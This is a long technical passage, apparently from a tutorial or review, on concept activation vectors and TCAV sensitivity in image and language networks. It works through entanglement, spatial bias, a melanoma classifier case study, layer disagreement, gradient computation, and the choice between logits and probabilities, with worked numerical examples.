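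The choice of dataset also affects explanations that don't use concept vectors. Ramaswamy and colleagues also explained the scene classifier's predictions with a regression on the objects present in each image. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when they used ADE20k, but plaything and road when they used Pascal. They advise choosing concept images that resemble the network's training data, although they acknowledge that few suitable labelled collections exist.

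They also recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they are supposed to explain. For example, another concept-based method explained the class "bathroom" with the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder to detect than bathrooms, so it seems unlikely that the network recognises bathrooms by first recognising these objects. However, the comparison favoured the scene classes, because the whole network was trained to recognise them, while the concepts had only a linear classifier fitted to the trained network's features. A concept that does badly in this comparison is suspect, but the network may still use it.

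In later studies, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues traced much of the misalignment to backgrounds, and Nicolson and colleagues found that changing the reference set alone can alter a vector's meaning.

### Entangled concepts

A vector for "red" may also respond to triangles. Nicolson and colleagues call such a vector entangled. Formally, a vector v for one concept is entangled with a second concept if v·a is higher for every example of the second concept than for any of that concept's reference examples. To look for entanglement, they usually compute a similarity matrix, which gives the cosine similarity between the vectors for each pair of concepts. Each entry is an average over many pairs of vectors fitted with different random images.

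Elements is a synthetic dataset designed for studying entanglement under controlled conditions. Each image contains four objects with a chosen colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". A network can classify the images accurately only if it has learned the concepts, so researchers know roughly how each concept should affect each class. A small six-layer network reached 99.98% accuracy on the standard version.

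The similarity between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" depended on which of three versions of a simpler form of the dataset the networks were trained on. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, the two vectors showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle, the vectors were almost as similar as two vectors computed for the same concept. Vectors for concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, tended to have negative similarity, so the vector for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

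Entanglement also affected the sensitivities. In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", alongside "striped" and "triangle", although colour plays no part in the definition of that class. The network correctly recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, including those with triangles of other colours. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably didn't use red, and that the high score came from the similarity between the vectors.

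The perfect accuracy shows that the network can recognise a striped triangle without red, but red may still affect the logit. Every red object in this dataset is a triangle, so a network could learn to use red as extra evidence without ever making a mistake. A direct test would be to show the network striped red squares, which the dataset excludes, and see whether the logit for "striped triangles" rises.

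The examples are another likely cause. The concept images for "red" contained only combinations allowed in the dataset, so every red object in them was a triangle, and no fitting method could have separated "red" from "triangle" using those images. Adding red squares and circles would be an obvious remedy. Real photos can have the same problem. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, "hedge" was among the concepts most similar to "sidewalk", and many of the hedge photos showed a path or road beside the hedge.

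Two concept vectors can be highly similar and still be correct for computing derivatives. In the two-value layer from the previous section, a₁ = s + d and a₂ = d. Raising s moves the activation along (1, 0), and raising d moves it along (1, 1). These are the correct directions for the two factors, though their cosine similarity is 0.71. The activation's dot product with (1, 0) is a₁, which changes with d as well as s. Its dot product with the classifier vector (1, −1) depends only on s, but the derivative along that vector had the wrong sign for the effect of s. A similarity matrix can't distinguish between examples that mix two concepts and a network that represents two concepts in overlapping directions. Refitting with examples in which the concepts vary independently helps to tell these cases apart.

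Low similarity is weak evidence of a good vector, since most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other. The matrix also covers only the concepts the analyst thought to include. If the "melanoma" photos all came from one hospital's camera and nobody fitted a vector for that camera, the matrix would not show that the melanoma vector partly stands for the camera.

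### Position in the image

A concept vector usually has separate weights for each position in a layer's grid. If all the striped objects in the examples are on the left, the vector may come to represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues call a vector spatially dependent if v·a is higher for every example with the concept in one location than for every example with it in another. Spatial dependence requires the activations to carry information about location, as they normally do in a convolutional network.

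To check whether a concept vector depends on position, researchers arrange its entries in the layer's original grid and compute the norm of the weights at each position. These spatial norms show which parts of the image could contribute to the sensitivity. For a concept that can appear anywhere, the norms should be roughly even.

In Elements, vectors fitted to examples with the concept anywhere in the image had even norms on average. When the concept appeared only on one side, the norms were nearly zero everywhere except on that side. Greying out the centre or the edges of ImageNet photos had a similar effect. Even without greying, individual vectors for "striped" had patchy norms, in a pattern that varied with the random images. The unevenness disappeared only in the average over many vectors, so a sensitivity computed with a single vector may depend on where the stripes are.

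Vectors for different positions can also be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, "stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score, while the score for "stripes on the right" was often indistinguishable from those of random vectors. This correctly showed that the network treated the two positions differently. They found a similar but weaker pattern in ViT-B16, a transformer that classifies images, although spatial norms are not available for that design.

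Where position shouldn't matter, randomly flipping the examples reduces accidental position bias. Giving each channel one weight for the whole image is a stronger remedy. For classifier vectors, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that this raised accuracy from 83% to 85% and the segmentation score from 0.16 to 0.19. But such a vector can't reveal whether a network treats left and right differently. Norms that are even across positions also don't establish what the vector stands for, since a vector for grass could have them too.

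### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues applied three of these checks (held-out accuracy, similarity matrices and spatial norms) to a medical example modelled on Yan and colleagues' 2023 study of skin-cancer diagnosis. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma in photos of skin lesions. They fitted vectors for 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks, and for three possible shortcuts: dark corners, dark borders and the presence of a ruler. For each concept, they used 70 example images and fitted 30 vectors with different random seeds.

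The vectors for the clinical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate with random photos as reference examples. The researchers then used photos that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, which raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%. The vectors for the shortcuts were 80% to 90% accurate.

At first, the sensitivities seemed to show that the network reasoned much as a doctor does. Irregular or atypical features had high TCAV scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Many of these scores agreed across layers, whichever reference examples the researchers used. The shortcuts often had no significant effect.

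The similarity matrix undermined this reading. When the reference photos lacked the feature, the vectors for concepts with opposite meanings were often the most similar. "Regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures", and zero or negative similarity with everything else. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared reference photos caused this. Both vectors point away from images without visible blood vessels, so both may largely represent "blood vessels present". The pattern disappeared with random reference photos, but those vectors were barely usable for recognising their concepts. The researchers concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could produce meaningful scores.

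A natural next step would be to fit one vector directly between regular and irregular examples, like the relative vectors of Kim and colleagues. This would remove what the two concepts share, although 70 images of each may be too few to find what distinguishes them.

The vectors for the shortcuts did better. Those for dark corners had high spatial norms in the corners, at least in the earlier layers. Those for dark borders had high norms only along the top, which suggested a bias in the examples. Randomly flipping the images raised accuracy and produced significant scores in more layers, but the norms remained lopsided. Nicolson and colleagues found weak evidence that dark corners affected the melanoma score. They drew no conclusion about rulers, for which the measured effect was positive in one layer and negative in a later one, although the accuracy of the vectors differed by less than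 one percentage point between the two layers.

They recommend fitting vectors in several layers, verifying that related concepts have the expected similarities, and inspecting the spatial norms. They also warn that a high score may reflect a different, entangled concept. They reviewed earlier papers that used concept vectors in medicine and computer vision and found that almost none had examined how these problems might affect the results. The few exceptions had fitted vectors in more than one layer.

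### Why layers disagree

Let f be the part of the network between two layers, so that the later activation is a₂ = f(a₁). Nicolson and colleagues define the concept vectors v₁ and v₂ as consistent if

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

for every input. A step along v₁ in the earlier layer then has the same effect as a step along v₂ in the later one. They proved that this is possible only if f is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly after each step of v₁, which is unlikely in a real network.

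No fixed step in the later layer can match the effect of adding v₁ for every input, even when the only thing between the layers is a single ReLU. Suppose adding v₁ raises the ReLU's input by 1. The output rises from 2 to 3 if the input was originally 2, but stays at 0 if it was −3.

In ResNet50, with steps about 1% as long as a typical activation, pairs of "striped" concept vectors came closer to satisfying the equation than random ones did. Even a later vector optimised to satisfy it left some error.

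Analysts don't need exact consistency, because two layers can lack it and still agree on whether a concept raises the logit. Nicolson and colleagues therefore counted how many layers had TCAV scores above the average for random vectors and how many below. If p is the share above, their consistency score is |2p − 1|, which is 1 when all the layers agree and 0 when they split evenly. If a fair coin toss decided whether each of eight layers fell above or below, the score would average about 0.27.

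The mean score was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a set of 16 concepts and 6 classes in ResNet50. A score of 0.87 means that about 93% of layers were on the majority side. Even splits were rare, at 5.5% of cases in Elements and 2.1% in ResNet50. But 23% of cases in Elements and 14% in ResNet50 scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

Vectors for the same concept can give different results in different layers, even when they are highly accurate. In Elements, the vectors for "cross" indicated a positive effect on "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative effect in the next, although the vectors for shapes were over 93% accurate in both. In ResNet50, the vectors for "striped" were over 96% accurate in every layer tested. In the last of these layers, they suggested that stripes raise the scores for tigers and leopards, while in earlier layers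 they showed no sensitivity.

Nicolson and colleagues suggest that each layer represents a different aspect of the concept. When they generated images that strongly matched the "car" vectors, those from early layers produced box-like shapes and those from later layers produced recognisable sections of cars. If so, sensitivity scores from different layers measure the effects of different things, even though the vectors are all labelled "car".

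The chain rule makes the disagreement more precise. Let c be the amount of stripes in an image, as before, and let h₁ and h₂ be the heads that follow the two layers. Then

dh/dc = ∇h₁(a₁) · da₁/dc = ∇h₂(a₂) · da₂/dc

Both expressions give the rate at which the same logit changes, so they must be equal. If v₁ and v₂ each pointed in the direction the activation moves when stripes appear in this image, the two sensitivities would have the same sign. When the signs differ, at least one vector points in a different direction for that image. This assumes that everything the network computes from the image passes through both layers, which isn't true if either layer is inside a branch that shortcuts bypass.

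The vectors may be inconsistent even if both were fitted well, because the analyst uses one vector per layer for all images, while the true direction can vary from image to image. To look for the cause, the analyst can take a small step along v₁, run the network forward, and compare the resulting change in the later layer with v₂. If pairs of images with and without the concept are available, the analyst can also compare each layer's vector with the actual differences between the pairs' activations.

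### Choosing layers

A sensible starting point is the layers where the vector classifies new examples reliably. In both Elements and ImageNet, accuracy tended to rise towards the output, so Nicolson and colleagues concentrated on later layers. They also argue that late activations contain less information irrelevant to the prediction and can represent more complex concepts. They left out the last convolutional layer because everything after it was linear, which made the sensitivity the same for every input.

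A sensible choice of layer depends on the concept, and later layers aren't always better. In the melanoma network, accuracy for dark borders and dark corners fell in later layers, probably because these concepts depend on position. In Elements, colours were easy to recognise in every layer, while shapes and textures were harder to recognise in one of the earliest.

Accuracy is also a poor guide for choosing among the later layers. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues repeated their test of the "dog" vector on ResNet50's 1,000 classes in other layers. Most layers gave similar results, but in several late ones the difference between dog breeds and other classes disappeared, although they expected the concept to be at least as easy to recognise there. Primates also had raised scores in the main experiment, which suggests that the vector partly represented "furry animal". Giving each channel one weight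 for the whole image reduced this effect.

The same test could help to choose a layer for other concepts if the analyst knows some classes that the concept should affect and some that it should not. The analyst should choose these classes in advance and leave out the class under investigation, to avoid the temptation to keep the layer that gives the expected answer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend choosing layers by how well the vector matches the concept, but say that the relation between layer and match needs more study.

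When layers disagree, the analyst should first discard those where the vector fails the earlier checks. If the remaining layers still disagree, as they did for rulers, the evidence doesn't support a claim about the network as a whole. Reporting each layer's result is more honest than averaging the results or taking a majority vote. The layers don't provide independent evidence, because their vectors all come from the same example images and can pick up the same distractor. In the melanoma network, many of the clinical concepts had consistent scores across layers even though their vectors didn't represent the labeled concepts.

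## Computing the sensitivity for one input

Given a layer and a concept vector v, an analyst can compute S(x) = ∇h(a)·v with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The arithmetic is simple and easy to check. It is harder to decide which output to differentiate, what to hold fixed when concepts overlap, and how to measure the size of a step.

### The algorithm

For an input x, the analyst:

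1. runs the network and records the activation a at the chosen layer;
2. picks one output number, such as the zebra logit;
3. computes the gradient of that number with respect to a;
4. takes the dot product of the gradient with v.

Step 3 uses backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training. Backpropagation starts at the output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time. Here it can stop at the chosen layer, and the network's weights don't change.

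A small head shows each step. It multiplies the activation by a weight matrix W, adds a bias b, applies a ReLU and takes a weighted sum with output weights q:

h(a) = q · ReLU(Wa + b)

W = [[1, 1], [2, −1]], b = (0, 1), q = (1, −2)

For a = (1, 2), the input to the ReLU is Wa + b = (3, 1). Both values are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the logit is 3 − 2 × 1 = 1.

Going backward, the logit's slopes with respect to the two ReLU outputs are the output weights, 1 and −2. The slopes with respect to the ReLU inputs are the same, since both units are active. Each activation value feeds both units through W, so its slope has two parts. For a₁ the slope is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, and for a₂ it is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−2) = 3. The gradient is (−3, 3). With the concept vector v = (−0.6, 0.8),

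S = (−3)(−0.6) + (3)(0.8) = 4.2

A finite difference confirms this result. Moving the activation by 0.01 along v gives (0.994, 2.008), which changes the ReLU outputs to 3.002 and 0.98 and raises the logit from 1 to 1.042. Dividing the 0.042 increase by 0.01 gives 4.2. The match is exact because this head is linear near a. A curved head would leave a small error, which usually shrinks with a central difference, where the difference between the logits at a + 0.01v and a − 0.01v is divided by 0.02.

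Researchers run the same check on large networks. For example, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares automatically computed derivatives with finite differences. If the step is too small, rounding error can distort the finite difference. When the logit is near 10 and S is 4.2, a step of 0.000001 changes the logit by only about four times the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers.

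The sensitivity calculation requires the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's activation. In *Gradient of activation arrays*, a question on the PyTorch forum, a user instead differentiated the layer's activation with respect to the image. The result had as many entries as the image, so its dot product with v was impossible. A wrong gradient of the same length as v would have produced a number without warning.

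### Backward and forward passes

The gradient in step 3 doesn't depend on v, so after one backward pass for the zebra logit, the analyst can compute the sensitivity to "striped", "dotted" and a hundred other concepts with one quick dot product each. The same pass also produces the gradient at every layer it crosses, so the analyst can use it to compute sensitivities at several layers. A different input or output requires a new gradient.

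The opposite case is one concept and many outputs, such as the effect of a "dog" vector on all 1,000 classes of an image classifier. A forward Jacobian-vector product computes all 1,000 sensitivities in one pass, whereas backpropagation would need 1,000 passes. The forward product treats v as a small change at the chosen layer and computes the resulting change at each later layer.

In the worked network, multiplying v by W gives Wv = (0.2, −2.0). The bias is constant, so it doesn't affect the change. Both ReLU units are active and leave these values as they are, and applying the output weights gives a slope of 0.2 + 4.0 = 4.2. If the network had 1,000 logits, the last step would use a separate set of output weights for each logit and give all 1,000 slopes.

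The Jacobian J has a row for each output and a column for each activation value. A backward pass computes one row, or a weighted sum of rows, while a forward product computes Jv, a weighted sum of columns. As a rough rule, backward passes take less compute than forward products when there are fewer outputs than concepts, and more when there are more outputs. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) uses forward products because it studies how image encoders, whose outputs are long vectors, respond to a limited number of random directions.

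### The effect of one concept on another

The target can also be a later layer's activation. Let J now be the Jacobian of that activation with respect to a. The derivative along v is then the vector Jv, which gives the rate at which each component of the later activation changes as a moves along v. In the worked network, with the ReLU outputs as the later layer, Jv = (0.2, −2.0).

To find out how this movement affects a second concept, the analyst projects it on a concept vector u from the later layer:

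uᵀJv

This is the rate at which the later activation's dot product with u rises as the earlier activation moves along v. For u = (0.8, −0.6), it is 0.16 + 1.2 = 1.36. If v stood for "striped" and u for "zebra-like coat", a positive value would mean that strengthening "striped" in the earlier layer also strengthens "zebra-like coat" in the later one.

The logit may not depend on that reading. The logit's slope along u is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0, so movement along u contributes 1.36 × 2.0 = 2.72 of the total S of 4.2. The remaining 1.48 comes from movement at right angles to u.

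Since u is used only for measurement, a classifier vector is a reasonable choice for it, even when it would be a poor choice for v.

A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, also uses separate vectors for reading and movement. Each feature has an encoder vector for detecting it and a decoder vector for adding it to the activation. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.57, though they were more alike for features that overlapped little with others.

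*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) computes the effect of one feature on another in this form, with a decoder vector as v and an encoder vector as u. It also compares the forward and backward ways of computing this effect, which agree in exact arithmetic. In a single-precision test on four text positions, they differed by 0.011% of the largest value the effect could have had, just over the paper's tolerance of 0.010%. A difference this small would rarely matter unless the effect was close to zero or to a cut-off.

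### Logit or probability

A logit can rise while the probability of its class falls. Suppose the example network has a second class whose logit rises along v with a slope of 5.0, and both classes have a probability of 0.5. The first class's logit rises with a slope of only 4.2, so its probability falls.

The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Taking logarithms gives log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j). Let s_j be the slope of logit j along v. The slope of the last term is the average of all the logit slopes, weighted by the probabilities, so

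slope of log p_k = s_k − Σ_j p_j s_j

The slope of p_k itself is p_k times this:

slope of p_k = p_k (s_k − Σ_j p_j s_j)

In the example, the weighted average is 0.5 × 4.2 + 0.5 × 5.0 = 4.6, so the slope of the first probability is 0.5 × (4.2 − 4.6) = −0.2. A class gains probability only if its logit rises faster than this average. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same relation for Grad-CAM, a method that turns layer gradients into heatmaps. The heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit heatmap and each other class's, so image regions that support two classes equally cancel out of the difference between them.

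Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall. Lerma and Lucas (2023) give the main argument against logits in their paper *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but if that quantity varies with the activation, it changes the slope of every logit. Two networks with identical predictions could therefore have logit sensitivities of opposite sign.

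*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier. A deliberate alteration made all the logits depend strongly on one corner position in a late layer. Heatmaps based on logits became badly distorted, while those based on probabilities stayed the same. Ordinary training may not produce anything so extreme, but the usual loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't constrain an amount added equally to every logit.

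Probabilities have a drawback too, because their slopes almost vanish when the network is nearly certain. The table shows the example at two levels of confidence in the first class.

| Output | Slope at probability 0.5 | Slope at probability 0.999 | Affected by a shared shift in the logits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4.2 | 4.2 | Yes |
| First logit minus second | −0.8 | −0.8 | No |
| Log-probability | −0.4 | −0.0008 | No |
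| Probability | −0.2 | −0.0008 | No |

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities but allow logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. This exception applies to concept sensitivity when its size matters. If only the sign matters, as in the TCAV score, a tiny slope is still usable as long as rounding error doesn't obscure its sign. When there is an obvious rival class, using the difference between the two logits avoids both problems and shows whether the concept favours "zebra" over "horse", for example.

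Evidence from other explanation methods doesn't settle whether to use the logit or the probability. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) planted known triggers in networks and tested which methods could find them. Methods in the Grad-CAM family tended to do better with probabilities, and methods that add up gradients along a path did better with logits. Results for plain gradient methods fluctuated. The paper also notes that users often don't distinguish between the two outputs. In work on concept vectors, *E-TCAV* differentiates the logit, while Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used the predicted probability for their "dog" scores.

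With two classes, the choice between logits and probabilities also affects what a negative result implies. Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, classified brain recordings as left-fist or right-fist movement. Eye movements counted against "left fist" in recordings of left-fist movement, but the researchers warn that this doesn't mean they count in favour of "right fist". The warning holds for logits, because both can fall at once. For probabilities, it holds only across different recordings, because the two probabilities for a single recording add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other.

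In a language model, a concept may correspond to many possible next words. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, therefore measure the total probability of a set of words, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. They show that its slope along v is a product of three factors:

- capacity, the spread of the logit slopes, weighted by the current probabilities;
- responsiveness, which is √(P(1 − P)) if the words have a total probability of P;
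- alignment, the correlation between a word's logit slope and its membership of the set.

The two-class example fits the same formula, with the first class as the only member of the set. The capacity is 0.4, the responsiveness is 0.5 and the alignment is −1, so the sensitivity is −0.2. The factors help explain why a sensitivity is small: the direction may barely affect the output, the words may be almost impossible in this context, or the direction may favour other words as much as these.

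Across four language models, Shafran and Geva found that difference-of-means vectors had only 90% more capacity than random directions, and classifier vectors only 38% more. Capacity was concentrated in few directions, equivalent to about 1% of the activation's dimensions, and these directions changed with the text.

This issue does not arise for networks that predict a single number, such as an exam grade. They have no softmax and no competing classes, so the analyst differentiates the predicted number directly.

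### What stays fixed when concepts overlap

"The effect of stripes, with everything else held fixed" has more than one meaning when concept vectors aren't at right angles. As an example, we can use the gradient (−3, 3) from the worked network with the concept vectors v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

Moving the activation along v₁ changes the logit at a rate of −3. It also changes the reading on v₂, meaning the dot product a·v₂, at a rate of v₁·v₂ = 0.6. To raise the reading on v₁ while the reading on v₂ stays constant, the activation has to move along a different direction d, with

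d·v₁ = 1 and d·v₂ = 0

The solution is d = (1, −0.75), and the logit's slope along it is −3 − 2.25 = −5.25.

The two answers are consistent. Moving along (0, 1.25) raises the reading on v₂ by 1 and keeps the reading on v₁ constant, and the slope in that direction is 3.75. A step along v₁ raises the first reading by 1 and the second by 0.6, so its total effect is −5.25 + 0.6 × 3.75 = −3.

The right choice depends on what the vectors represent. In the earlier distractor example (a₁ = s + d, a₂ = d), increasing the concept s moves the activation along (1, 0), and increasing the distractor d moves it along (1, 1). Moving along (1, 0) therefore keeps the distractor fixed. Holding the reading on (1, 1) constant instead gives the direction (1, −1), the classifier vector that gave the wrong sign.

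Now suppose the analyst has classifier vectors, (1, −1) for the concept and (0, 1) for the distractor, whose readings are exactly s and d. Raising the first reading while holding the second constant means moving along (1, 0), which is the correct direction. So the analyst should move along v₁ itself when the vectors describe movement, but when they work as detectors, holding the other readings constant can recover the right movement if the set includes the relevant distractors.

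When there are more values than concepts, many directions satisfy the conditions, and a common choice is the shortest. This direction changes when the analyst adds another concept, and it becomes long when two concept vectors are nearly parallel. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, it is about seven times as long as v₁, so small errors in the vectors can dominate the answer.

Sensitivity to a concept is also ambiguous when researchers describe a network's internal vector as a weighted sum of concept vectors. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) computes the sensitivity to one weight while holding the others fixed. It notes that this isn't the total derivative, because if the internal vector changed, the fitting procedure would choose new weights for all the concepts and might drop some or add others.

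### Measuring the size of a step

Because v has length one, S is the change in the output per unit of distance, and that unit is arbitrary. If we multiply the example network's activations by 10 and divide W by 10, every prediction stays the same, but the gradient shrinks to (−0.3, 0.3) and S falls from 4.2 to 0.42.

Multiplying S by the average length of the layer's activations fixes this problem. If that average is 2.24, the length of (1, 2), the scaled sensitivity is about 9.4 both before and after the change. This means that a step of 1% of that average length raises the logit by about 0.094.

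This correction works only when all the values grow or shrink by the same factor. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) considers any reversible change of coordinates at a layer that the next layer's weights undo. The network still computes the same function, but lengths and angles in the layer can change. If we convert both the gradient and the concept vector v to the new coordinates, their dot product stays the same. If we then rescale v to length one, the result depends on the choice of coordinates.

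Alternatively, each activation value can be standardised by dividing it by its standard deviation across the data, as in the neutrino study. The gradient and the vector must then use the same coordinates, because combining a vector fitted to standardised activations with a gradient for the raw ones gives a meaningless number. Another option is to leave the difference-of-means vector at its original length. The dot product then estimates how much the logit would change if the activations moved by the difference between the concept and reference means, assuming the slope stayed constant.

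Some researchers use only the angle between v and the gradient. In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, a study of networks that grade spoken English, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) based their main measure on the cosine similarity between the concept vector and the gradient. They also scaled each concept vector to the average activation length so that layers would be comparable, but this didn't affect their main measure because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length.

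Cosines aren't automatically comparable between layers either, because chance cosines are larger in smaller layers. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the gradient in 600 dimensions and 0.22 in 20. In one grader, the cosine for speakers at or above a basic level of English rose from 0.19 in a layer with 600 values to 0.54 in a later layer with 20. Labroo and colleagues took this as a sign that the grader became more sensitive to proficiency near its output, but the earlier layer's result is stronger relative to chance.

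### Image positions and text tokens

For an image network, the gradient has the same grid of positions and channels as the activation. The analyst has to flatten the gradient in the same order as v. Keeping the dot product's terms separate by position shows where in the image the sensitivity comes from, as in the maps of the FunnyBirds wings.

To use a concept vector with one weight per channel, the analyst repeats it at every position in the layer's grid, so the derivative measures the effect of adding the concept everywhere at once. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has 49 positions, so repeating a channel vector of norm 1 produces a vector of norm 7, the square root of 49. Dividing the repeated vector by its norm makes the reported sensitivity seven times smaller.

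For text, we must also choose a token, the word or part of a word that a language model processes as one unit. In the usual design, each token has its own activation, and a change at one token can affect the predictions at that token and all later ones. A concept may clearly affect a later word without affecting the next one. Shafran and Geva therefore added up the slopes at the current position and the nine after it, stopping there because the effect had levelled off for most concepts.

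This sum keeps the words fixed. A language model generating text might choose a different word after the change, which would alter the rest of the text, but the derivative doesn't include that effect. The sparse-autoencoder study held even more constant by taking its Jacobian at a single position and fixing everything that earlier positions contributed.

In other text networks, the layer's activation covers the whole passage, so the concept examples and the text under study must be the same length. A tutorial for the software library Captum, on a film-review classifier, pads or cuts every text to seven tokens. Its examples for "positive adjectives" put words such as "good" and "fantastic" in different places, so that the vector depends less on their position.

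### Kinks

At the corner of a ReLU, the derivative depends on which way the activation moves. If the worked network's bias is changed from (0, 1) to (0, 0), the second unit's input is exactly zero. A step along v makes that input negative, so the unit stays off and the logit rises with a slope of 0.2. A step the opposite way turns the unit on, and the slope on that side is 4.2. Software that sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 returns 0.2, while a central difference gives 2.2, the average of the two one-sided slopes.

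An activation rarely lands exactly on a corner, but it is often close to one. With the original bias, the second unit switches off after a step of 0.5 along v, so a finite-difference check must use a step smaller than 0.5.

A unit that is switched off also passes back a slope of zero, however close it is to switching on. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares derivatives between features in neighbouring layers with the result of lowering the earlier feature by 1. The two were usually about equal, but in roughly 2.5% of the samples the derivative was near zero and the later feature still changed a lot. A sensitivity of zero can therefore miss the effect of a larger change along the concept vector, so it is worth repeating the check with a few larger steps.

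Limits on a concept's weight have a similar effect. If the weight can't be negative and is currently zero, it can only increase, so the derivative describes only the effect of adding the concept.

### Software conventions

Captum, a library for PyTorch networks, has a TCAV class that follows the steps above. According to its documentation page, *Concept-based Interpretability*, the class trains a linear classifier, computes the layer's gradients for the chosen output and takes their dot product with the classifier's weights. The user chooses the output with the `target` argument. That output is a probability if the network ends in a softmax, or a logit if it ends one step earlier.

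Captum's documentation uses "TCAV score" for both the dot product for a single input and the share of dot products that are positive. It takes the classifier's trained weights as the concept vector and doesn't mention scaling them to length one, so an analyst who needs the size of S has to scale them separately. Captum can also replace the gradient with other measures of a layer's importance, and the result is then no longer a directional derivative. When there are only two sets of examples, the documentation's sample classifier gives the second set a vector and the first set its exact opposite, so a low score for "random" adds no information to a high score for "striped".

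Xplique, another library, defines the sensitivity on the logit, as Kim and colleagues do. The TCAV code quoted in the PyTorch forum question instead uses a gradient that points towards a lower probability for the class, as the gradient of a training loss does, so it counts a concept as positive when the dot product is negative. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, which is minus the log-probability of the class, the code measures the slope of the log-probability and can disagree in sign with the published formula. An analyst who copies the gradient but misses the reversed comparison will get every sign wrong. An analyst can check the sign by taking a small step along v and seeing whether the chosen output rises.

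## Checking whether the slope holds over a larger change

Treating S(x) as the effect of adding a concept relies on two linear approximations. First, as stripes appear in an image, the activation at the chosen layer should move in a single direction v, the same for every image. Second, as the activation moves along v, the head's output should keep changing at the rate S(x).

Either approximation can fail while the other holds. The second is easier to test because an analyst can move the activation and rerun the head without new images. Testing the first requires knowing how activations respond when the concept really changes.

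### Plotting the output against the step

In the small network from the previous section, the sensitivity at the activation (1, 2) is 4.2, so a step of 1 along v = (−0.6, 0.8) would raise the logit by 4.2 if the slope held. The step raises the logit by only 2.2, because the second ReLU unit switches off at a step of 0.5 and the slope beyond that point is 0.2.

| Step along v | Logit | Actual change | Change predicted from S |
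|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.2 | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| −0.5 | −1.1 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| 2 | 3.4 | +2.4 | +8.4 |

The change predicted from the slope is exact for backward steps but inaccurate for the larger forward steps. At a step of 1, weakening the concept changes the logit almost twice as much as strengthening it does.

For a smooth head, the second-order Taylor expansion describes how the slope goes wrong:

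h(a + tv) ≈ h(a) + tS + ½t² vᵀHv

Here t is the step, H is the Hessian (the table of second partial derivatives of h at a), and vᵀHv is the rate at which the slope changes along v. The derivative approximates the change well as long as ½t|vᵀHv| is small compared with |S|. For the earlier head h(a) = a₁² − 0.75a₂, vᵀHv is 0.72. At the activation (0, 2), a step of t changes the output by −0.6t + 0.36t². This change becomes positive once t exceeds about 1.67, so a step of 2 raised the logit although the sensitivity was negative.

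This formula is less useful for networks built from ReLUs. Their heads consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, so the second derivatives of a logit are zero wherever they exist. In the worked network, the second-order term at (1, 2) is zero, yet the prediction for a step of 1 is off by 2.0. A finite version of the second derivative can detect the bend:

[h(a + tv) − 2h(a) + h(a − tv)] / t²

It is 0 for t = 0.1 and −2 for t = 1. But this requires running the head on moved activations, and at that point the analyst may as well plot the whole curve:

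1. choose a range of steps in both directions that real activations could plausibly cover;
2. add each step to the activation, run the head and plot the output;
3. fit a straight line and compare its slope with S;
4. repeat with random vectors of the same length.

The slope fitted to the steps from −1 to 1 in the table is 3.4, not far from 4.2. The plot is more informative because it shows that the curve is straight on one side and nearly flat on the other.

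The random vectors show how much the output changes when the activation moves the same distance in an arbitrary direction. If they lower the zebra logit as much as a step away from "striped" does, the drop from the "striped" step is weak evidence about stripes. However, in a layer with thousands of values, a random direction probably has little to do with anything the network computes, so having a larger effect than one is a weak test. A stricter comparison uses vectors fitted to the same examples after shuffling the concept and reference labels.

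### Steps that no input could produce

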